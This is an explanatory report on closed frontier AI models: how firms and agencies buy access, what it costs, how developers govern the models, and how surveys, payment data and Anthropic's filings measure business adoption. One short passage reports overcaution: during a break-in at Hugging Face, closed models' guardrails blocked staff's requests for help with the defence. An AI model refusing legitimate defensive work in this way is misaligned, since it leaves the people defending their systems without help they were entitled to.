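# How American companies and government agencies use closed frontier AI models, and how the developers govern them

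## What a closed AI service is and how customers reach it

A closed, or proprietary, frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time, which the developer keeps on computers under its own or a partner's control and offers to others only as a service. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. American companies use them to write software, deal with customers and work through documents, and federal agencies buy them too. Since no customer holds a copy, the developer can change, limit or withdraw the model after customers have bought access. Customers set their own rules for staff, and lawmakers have started to write rules for the developers.

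### What stays with the developer

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training. These weights never leave the provider's servers, as *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* explains. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and, with further training, change how it behaves. The weights file can be very large. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone may download, at 3 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company.

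A customer therefore rents access to the model. An employee types a question or attaches a file. The provider's software splits the material into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and the model computes its reply one token at a time. The provider sends back the reply and records how many tokens went in and came out. The heavy computing happens on the provider's side, so an old laptop is enough. The customer sees the reply but not the weights or the provider's filters.

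An agent is a model that repeats this exchange many times to carry out a task, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or company software. To fix a faulty program, for example, an agent opens the relevant files, proposes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. The tools may run on the customer's own machines and make changes there, but the model that selects each step runs on the provider's machines, and whatever the agent reads passes through them too.

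### The ways in

Most office workers use a closed model through a staff subscription, for which their employer pays a fixed monthly fee per person, or "seat". From August 2026, ChatGPT Business costs $25 a month for a Standard seat and $125 for a Premium one, or $20 and $100 with annual billing (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Premium seats for ChatGPT Business*). The Premium seat allows five times the usage and has no five-hour limit. Anthropic charges the same prices for its Claude Team plan, according to a Japanese comparison of business plans (一色, 2026, *AIをよく使う社員だけ5倍に*). Claude Team is limited to 150 seats and ChatGPT Business to 200, so a company that needs more has to negotiate an enterprise contract.

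Each seat comes with a usage allowance whose size is hard to pin down. OpenAI told customers that it could not convert "five times" into a fixed number of tokens or messages, because use depends on the model and the task. Once a team has used up its allowance, the employer can buy prepaid credits. The price of a seat also determines which models it includes. On Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page for individuals, the $20 Pro plan offers Fable, the company's top model family, only with extra credits, while the $100 Max plan includes it for up to half of the weekly limit. Seats now give access to more than they once did. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced a single enterprise product that combines the chat window with Cowork, the company's agent.

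Software developers usually connect instead through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. They pay by the token, at prices quoted per million tokens, and output typically costs five times as much as input. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) listed $2 for input and $10 for output for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and twice those prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At the Opus price, a 30,000-word contract (about 40,000 tokens) costs 16 cents to read, and a summary of 1,500 words adds 4 cents.

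When a model works as an agent, it retains nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends the record of the work so far with every step. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, fifty steps use 5 million input tokens, which cost $20 at the same price. Providers reduce this cost by discounting text they have recently processed. For Muse Ember, a small model from Meta, the discount cuts the input price from 10 cents per million tokens to 0.4 cents, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

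The developer sets both the price and the unit it bills by. A change in how Claude Opus 4.7 split text into tokens raised some customers' bills by as much as 27% while the published price stayed the same, according to TechRadar's *The way we use and pay for AI is changing*, an opinion piece by a consultant. The same article describes a shift in 2026 from flat fees towards charging by usage. In May, Anthropic announced that it would remove agent use from its Claude subscriptions and charge it to a metered pool of credits. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, set June 1 for its own move to token-based credits.

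A cloud marketplace is a catalogue of models that a cloud company sells alongside storage and computing. Meta, for example, sells its Muse models both directly and through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, Mint reported. The customer still pays for use, but the charge appears on an existing cloud bill and the cloud company handles the data. A business that already stores its records with that cloud company can avoid adding a new supplier and going through a new security review.

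Many people use a closed model that a software company has built into its own product, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, a code editor that runs models from several developers. The customer pays the software company. 一色 found that a Standard seat for Cursor cost $40 a month in August 2026, and that Cursor by default bills afterwards for use beyond the allowance. The customer's text passes through at least two companies, the software maker and whoever runs the model, and the customer may have a contract with only one of them.

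Government versions are separate editions of a service for public bodies. In January 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run within their own space in Microsoft's cloud. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies. Agencies still pay by seat or by use, but their data is kept in a different place because federal information has to stay on systems that meet federal security requirements. Cloud providers usually show that they meet these requirements through authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government data.

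All these routes put the customer's text on a supplier's machines. Whether the supplier may also train future models on that text depends on the terms, which can differ between routes even at a single company. Meta does not train on data sent through its standard API. ENTER.CO's *Muse Wonder y Full* explains that subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, by default let Meta train on their prompts, code, files and the model's replies in return for more usage. They can switch this off, but only for what they send afterward. Meta also openly offers API customers a heavy discount, through a "Contributor" tier, in return for permission to train on their data. If a firm's programmers sign up for Muse Code individually, Meta could therefore train on source code that the firm would have kept out of training by using the standard API. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default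 in March 2023, and the other large developers have generally followed that practice for their business products.

### Who sells closed models, and how far ahead they are

The main developers of closed models in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models, compared with many providers of downloadable ones.

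Meta is partly a closed-model developer. For years it published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model with a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) judged even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said then that it hoped to open later versions, and in October it offered the weights of Muse Spark Open for download under a licence with limited commercial terms (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It also has a smaller downloadable model, Muse Glimmer. Its strongest models are still services. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) put Muse Wonder on the API and reserved Muse Wonder Full for Muse Code subscribers. Google and OpenAI also publish weights for some models, the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but keep their best ones closed, so "closed" describes a model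 better than a company.

Downloadable models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a downloadable model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a benchmark index that stays comparable over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so closed models led by about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

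These figures depend on the date they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the other 29 days passed without a better downloadable model. The lead also covers only models the public can buy, and Raschka notes that the developers may have had models at these levels earlier in private. Internal deployment, meaning use by a developer's own staff and systems, often begins before any release.

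Other measures give a somewhat longer lead. In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated the lead at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* pointed out that this figure compares models that both run in large data centres. The best downloadable model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on the index that Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A business that wants to keep everything in its own server room therefore has to use a model more than four months behind the leader.

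The value of closed models' lead depends on the job. The research firm RedMonk, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), argues that buyers should ask whether a model is good enough for the work, and that downloadable models became good enough between April and July 2026. This is persuasive for routine tasks. But closed models still lead on reasoning and on long tasks that use tools, according to Mozilla data reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, so buyers who do such work have good reason to pay for the newest closed model.

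### Running a downloaded model instead

The alternative is to download a model's weights and run them, which takes powerful hardware for the largest models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concluded that such a model is open but that most people who have it cannot run it. Muse Spark Open is smaller, and Meta says two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold it. Whoever runs a model also takes on its security, updates and legal compliance, which a closed provider handles for its customers. For most businesses, that convenience probably matters as much as the three-month lead in capability.

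According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, closed developers retire old models, sometimes at 60 days' notice, and when Anthropic removed two Claude models from its API, every application that called them had to move to another model or stop working. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as they have machines to run it.

The owner can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same weights, study what happens inside the model as it computes, and train the model further on the owner's records. But the owner cannot see how the model was made. Of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted, none came with the recipe for its training data, so even a model that a bank runs on its own hardware may have learned from sources the bank cannot check.

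The biggest difference between closed and downloadable models is who controls them. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked closed frontier models for help with the defence, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. The company completed the work with GLM, a downloadable Chinese model without those restrictions, according to @IT. The guardrails are meant to keep attackers from getting the same help, but attackers can also download GLM.

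A middle option is to use a downloadable model run by a hosting company, which charges by the token. Meta lists seven such hosts for Muse Spark Open. The customer still sends its text to an outside company, but if one host raises its price or drops the model, another can offer the same one. This option is not necessarily cheaper than a closed service. Moonshot, for example, charges as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol.

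### Where the rules arise

Suppose a bank wants an agent to search its own payment software for security flaws. Three sets of rules bear on the request.

The bank makes the first set itself, deciding which employees have seats, which systems the agent can reach and how much each team may spend. The closed developers supply some of the controls. For example, Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports on what staff use the model for and a shared budget for each team.

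The bank then signs a contract that sets the price, what the developer may do with the bank's data, which uses are forbidden, and who bears the risk of changes, such as a change in price. Anthropic reserves the right to change its plans for individuals, and their prices, at its discretion. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but the consultant writing in TechRadar found that many companies had signed agreements with no notice period for price changes and no right to audit how their usage was measured.

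The developer sets the remaining rules, and the bank has no say in them. They include safeguards against misuse, theft or unintended action, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and security. A developer may give only vetted customers access to a model's full ability to find security flaws, through what is known as a verified access programme. If the bank is outside the programme, it cannot unlock the feature by changing its settings or paying more.

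Developers decide many of a model's safeguards before it reaches any customer. Most large developers have a safety framework, a written policy that calls for stronger safeguards when a model's dangerous abilities reach set levels, called capability thresholds. With a new model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open itself and said, on releasing it, that the model had met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release.

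## How many American businesses use AI, and whose models they pay for

Estimates of how many American businesses use AI differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025, which gave rates of 18%, 41% and 78%. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, reported in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that 46.6% of its customers paid for AI that December. The four measures differ in whom they cover, what they count as use and how they weight the answers.

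| Measure | Who supplies the answer | What counts | Late 2025 | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms with employees, each counted once | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | What share of businesses use AI? |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Senior executives, with firms weighted by number of employees | AI use by the firm | 78% | What share of workers are at a firm that uses AI? |
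| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in the person's own job | 41% | What share of workers use generative AI at work? |
| Ramp AI Index | Payment records of Ramp's customers | Payment for an AI product | 46.6% | Which developers do paying customers choose? |

### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's survey is the best source for the share of all American businesses that use AI, and it also gives the lowest figure. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a sample of about 1.2 million employer businesses each year and splits it into six groups. It contacts one group, about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every twelve weeks. The sample leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, so the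 results don't cover government agencies.

The survey is voluntary, and Allen put the replies at about 20,000 a round in late 2025, or roughly one firm in ten. The Bureau weights the replies by state, industry and size to make up for missing ones. If restaurants reply less often than law firms, for example, each restaurant's reply counts for more. Weighting cannot correct the results if, among similar firms in the same state, AI users are more or less willing to reply than non-users. About 10% or 11% of respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. The Bureau keeps them in the total, and leaving them out would raise a rate of 18% to 20%.

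The share of American businesses using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the last survey round of that period, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Firms with 20 or more employees accounted for the growth over those months, since the rate for smaller firms did not change significantly.

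Growth has since picked up. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the Census releases, lists the national share of businesses that report using AI as 24.6% for the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, and 25.0% for the two weeks ending November 1.

Large firms are still much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six rounds up to October 4 and found rates of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Below that size the rates vary little, and firms with one to four employees have a slightly higher rate (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%). Allen saw a similar pattern in 2025 and pointed to research finding that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI.

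### What changed when the Bureau changed its question

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the past two weeks. Many respondents interpreted this narrowly. In interviews described in a Census document that Ramp quotes, some said the question did not apply to them because they did not think their business produced goods or services. Others answered no even though they were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

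On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). This was because the new question counted more existing use, not because firms suddenly adopted AI that autumn. There are no data for the six weeks before the switch because a federal shutdown had stopped the survey.

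Growth therefore has to be measured separately before and after the wording changed in November 2025. Under the old wording, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, according to Allen. Under the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of about 42%. A chart that joins the two series has a jump caused by the change in wording.

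The new question probably still misses some AI use. The European Union's equivalent survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Among European firms, use for any purpose is about five times as common as use in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the 7% of American firms that reported production use in early 2025 and got 34%, twice what the Bureau found when it asked the broader question. The 34% is rough because it assumes that American firms spread AI across their departments as European firms do. But the Bureau itself has found higher rates in supplements that asked about more technologies or more business functions, which also suggests that its count is low.

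The Bureau made a second change on October 19, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly AI. It also replaced technical examples such as machine learning with tasks such as coding, customer service and pricing. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. Changes of that size are ordinary for this survey, in which the rate dropped 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026 with no change of wording. Still, the unfamiliar name could have lowered the count while the plainer examples raised it, and two rounds are too few to tell.

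### The 2025 fall among large firms

In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures on AI use. Among firms with 250 or more employees, use peaked at about 14% in July and fell to about 12% by late August. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* reported this as the first consistent decline since 2023 and suggested that firms were disappointed with their returns. This explanation was a guess, because the chart showed only rates of use.

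The fall may have been partly chance. By Allen's count, large firms made up 2.2% of the survey's replies in late 2025, which is about 440 firms a round. With so few replies, even an average over several rounds can shift by about a percentage point by chance.

The shutdown and the new question ended the old measure within weeks, so nobody can tell whether it would have recovered. Willison found that under the new wording, the rate for the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, and the rates for the other size groups rose too. If large firms did pull back in the summer of 2025, they did so only briefly.

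### Counting firms, jobs and workers

Surveys can give different figures for AI use and all be correct, because they count different things. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 workers each and do not use AI, and the tenth has 910 workers and does. A survey that counts each firm once gives 10%. A survey that weights firms by employment gives 91%, because 910 of the 1,000 workers are at the firm that uses AI. If only 300 of those 910 use AI themselves, a survey of workers gives 30%.

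According to the figures Allen used, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but have 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and have 56.2% of the jobs. If every firm in the larger group used AI and no other firm did, the AI adoption rate would be under 1% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employment.

The 78% in Allen's comparison is weighted by employment, meaning that about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. It comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. Allen treats it as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools, because the figure includes all of a firm's workers even if only one department uses AI. The share working at firms that use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, was 54%.

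Allen considers differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis the biggest reason for the gap between 18% and 78%, but weighting by employment closes only part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that weighting the Bureau's own survey for the same winter this way raises the figure from 18% to 32%. That leaves 46 points to explain. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever opens the Bureau's email. Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report using AI, now that it counts as a sign of efficiency. The Bureau designed its original question to capture substantial use, and Allen thinks respondents may still read the new one that way.

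In November 2025, 41% of workers said they themselves used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

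Estimates of AI adoption can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses, and 86% of them used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21% and 24% at about the same time. The alumni are a select group because they completed a business course paid for by Goldman Sachs. Only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

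### Whether firms predict their own use

The Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels that the Bureau of Economic Analysis published in July 2026, compared those expectations with the use that firms reported six months later. On average the two were within 2 percentage points of each other, although accuracy varied greatly by industry, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. A gap of 2 points is small relative to a usage rate of 25%, but large relative to the 3% to 9% that the old question produced for most of the time it was asked.

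Firms at first overestimated how fast their use of AI would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, their survey answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported. Use then briefly exceeded expectations before the two converged. In late 2025, a little over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Finance and professional services firms still underestimated how much their own use would grow.

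Highfill and Samuels say their results fit a learning curve but that a longer series is needed to confirm it. The newest Census figures give some reason to doubt it. In the rounds up to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By the start of November, 25.0% were using it, so firms seem to be underestimating again, although the Bureau had reworded its question by then. The comparison also uses totals, which can be right even when many individual firms are wrong in opposite directions.

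The paper also compares the reasons firms gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later production figures for their industries, to see whether firms got what they wanted from AI. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had adopted AI to widen their range of goods or services. Where firms had adopted it to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The paper calls the link between motives and results murky. These firms adopted AI years before ChatGPT existed, so the findings provide little evidence about closed frontier models.

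### Which developers firms pay

Ramp bases its index on its customers' card and invoice payments, so the index does not depend on survey respondents understanding a question. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI model, platform or tool. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now includes the index in FRED, its public database.

Although Ramp writes of "U.S. businesses", its percentages describe its own customers. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) pointed out that these customers lean towards technology-minded early adopters. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its 50.4% AI adoption rate for March 2026 with a government estimate of 18.9% from the Census survey. Ramp misses firms that only use free tools, which the Census survey includes, so Ramp's figure should be lower on definitions alone. Ramp's customers are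 probably much keener on AI than the typical firm, and the Census survey probably undercounts.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, gives the latest figures, which are for October 2026. In that month 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI. Anthropic was paid by 44.8% of customers, OpenAI by 40.6%, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, by 6.3%, up 2.2 points in a month. These shares add up to more than 56.8% because many firms pay more than one developer. At least 28.6% of customers must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, since the two shares total 85.4% and only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI. In February Kharazian (2026) had put that overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before, and wondered whether firms were trying out a second supplier and would later settle on one, which they had not done by October.

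Anthropic's lead is recent. In December 2025 it had 16.7% of Ramp's customers and OpenAI had 36.8%. Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's published figures do not form one continuous series, so comparing the two companies within a single month is safer than following either one over time. The figures Ramp gave in July imply that both companies' shares in May were about seven points higher than those first published for April. Two rivals are unlikely to have grown that much in the same month, so Ramp has probably revised its data or its method.

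Ramp found that only 4.3% of its customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but warned that this was probably an undercount because many businesses get Gemini at no extra charge with Google's office software. Ramp's figures also exclude free use of ChatGPT, and Axios noted that counting it would raise OpenAI's figure.

Industry matters more than company size for AI use in Ramp's data, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Information and finance lead, as they do in the Census survey. But health care is below retail in Ramp's data, while in the Census survey health care is slightly above the national rate and retail is well below it. One likely reason is that the shops and clinics that use Ramp are not typical of their industries.

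The number of customers is also a poor measure of how much businesses use AI. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, less than the price of a ChatGPT Business seat for each worker. The median for the top 1% of firms was about $10,200. Those firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses in Ramp's data, and most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

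### How much of this is closed frontier models

No measure gives the share of American businesses that use closed frontier models. Until October 2026, the Census Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, so a shop whose phone line recognises speech could truthfully say it used AI. The executives' survey separates out language models but doesn't distinguish closed models from ones the firm has downloaded.

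Ramp's data come closest to measuring closed-model use, because they track payments to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell mainly closed models. At least 44.8% of Ramp's customers therefore paid a closed-model developer in October 2026. The share using closed models is probably higher, because a firm can also get them through a cloud marketplace or another company's software, and those payments may not be recorded under the developer's name.

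Ramp estimates the use of downloadable models from payments to model-serving platforms, which offer many models through one connection. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that 6.4% of the customers that spent on AI in August used such platforms, or 3.6% of all customers. Some of them use the platforms for closed models, so Ramp thinks the share using downloadable models is lower. But the estimate also misses firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, because they pay no platform. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell closed models, in June.

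Even firms that pay a closed developer do not always use its best models. According to Ramp, the share of tokens processed by the top families (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol) peaked at 53% in August and then fell to 45%. Cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet processed much of the rest, and some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. The top families and OpenAI's Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, since they cost more per token.

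The Census rate of 25% covers all AI use, so if every firm answered accurately, at most 25% of firms across the economy would use closed frontier models in their work. The European comparison suggests that many firms do not report all their use, so the true share could be higher.

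## What businesses use the models for and what they gain

How much a model changes a firm's work depends on how the firm uses it. Many firms start with a pilot, in which a few people try the model on a handful of tasks. The firm may then give its staff access to use the model as they see fit, such as for drafting emails or looking things up. A bigger step is to build the model into a process, so that every invoice, for example, goes through it before a clerk approves the payment. In the most automated setup, an agent does a whole job by itself and a person looks only at the result.

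No survey counts the firms at each of these stages, but the evidence on how widely AI spreads inside firms suggests that most firms using it have gone little further than staff use.

### How far AI spreads inside a firm

The most detailed American evidence comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and five co-authors. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey included extra questions on which business functions used AI and which tasks workers did with generative AI. About 117,000 businesses replied.

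Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI in at least one function, compared with 18% of all firms (32% weighted by employment). Of the adopters, 57% used AI in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and the least common were distribution, production and sourcing. Work in the most common functions is largely text and code, which language models handle well. Experimenting there is probably also cheaper, since a weak draft of an advert costs less than a stopped production line.

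Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that some staff use AI without any formal adoption by the firm. A firm might also use AI when its staff don't, for example by running a chatbot on its website. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% of firms limited it to three types of task or fewer.

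Two thirds of firms (66%) used AI only to augment tasks, meaning that it helped workers who still did the job. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had done so for only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether AI helps with a task or takes it over also matters for pay, because tasks that a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market.

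The Census economists also found that firms with better commercial performance tended to use AI in more functions and tasks, and to invest more in it. This correlation does not show which came first, since successful firms have more money to spend on AI. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Once the economists controlled for those two factors, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts. One possible explanation is that workers who use AI as a helper keep much the same jobs, while a redesigned process may need fewer people. The pattern rests on the small minority of firms that reported cuts.

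### Why firms stop there

The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which would total about $280 billion across private employers. The bank takes the rise as a sign that firms are moving beyond experiments. But a few heavy spenders can pull up the average. The median firm among Ramp's customers was spending at an annual rate of less than $200 per employee in October.

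Agents make spending harder to predict because each step they take adds to the bill. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The account is second-hand and the client is unnamed, but it gives firms that hear it a reason to control their agents closely. Some buyers look for cheaper models instead. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

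Training is another obstacle. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a review of the research up to March 2026, cites a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. Managers used it at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Teaching people which work to give the model, and changing the procedures around that work, takes much longer than buying seats.

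### What the developers' logs show

Developers can see what customers send to their models, and Anthropic publishes periodic studies of this traffic, the Anthropic Economic Index. In September 2025 Anthropic first reported on business use through its API. Coding was the largest use in both the API and the chat product. Coding and office and administrative tasks each made up a larger share of use in the API than in chat. Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of chat use in November 2025. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) put that share at 19% and found that coding was moving from chat, where a person and the model work together, to API workflows that run with less human involvement.

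Software development is where firms have gone furthest in letting agents work alone. At Anthropic, an extreme case, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026.

Marketing is the most common use in the Census survey and coding is the most common in Anthropic's logs because the survey counts the firms that use AI for each task, while the logs measure the amount of use. A software company running agents all day generates far more use than a florist drafting ads.

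Unlike a survey, a seller's logs don't rely on anyone's memory or interpretation, but their coverage is narrower. Anthropic's figures for its own API leave out customers who come through a cloud marketplace, and for a product built on Claude, the logs may identify only its maker. The seller also decides which results to publish.

Most importantly, the logs end when the model replies, so they don't show whether a programmer kept the code or had to repair it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledged that the company had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and reported first results from a user survey launched in April. A survey of current users still misses people who tried Claude and gave up. The same problem affects a March finding that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. They may have learned to use the model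 better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it.

### What customers pay Anthropic

Spending is another kind of evidence. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and a week later *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added figures up to the end of September. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so its numbers are more trustworthy than those on a marketing page.

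Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Over the previous twelve months, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. These figures include customers outside the United States.

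Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment research firm, attributes 74% of revenue over those twelve months to the 11,900 large accounts. That is $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers averaged roughly $230. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is around $1.7 billion each, more than most companies could plausibly spend on AI for their own staff. Anthropic did not name the five. Some may be companies that resell Claude or build it into their own products, in which case the firms that use it are those companies' customers.

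*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic. At $20 a month per seat, that pays for about 400 seats for a year. A company with 50,000 employees could spend that much on a pilot, so the figure doesn't necessarily indicate deep adoption.

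The growth in spending by existing customers is more telling. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that this means a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900. That figure already accounts for customers who left. Sacra found that metered use brought in 79% of revenue over the nine months and subscriptions 21%, so most of the money came from work that customers ran rather than from unused seats. Muppidi and Hirsch add that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. These facts suggest that buyers think the models are worth the price. They don't show that the buyers are right, because an agent that wastes tokens adds to revenue just as a useful one does.

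Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It also returned to an operating loss, losing $567 million after operating income of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts had reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

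Computing is Anthropic's main cost, at $18.8 billion over nine months. That was about 57% of revenue, down from 201% in the first half of 2025. These figures include training new models as well as answering customers, so they do not show whether Anthropic makes or loses money on a typical request. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. It must pay some of that even if customers stop increasing their use.

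### Gains on single tasks

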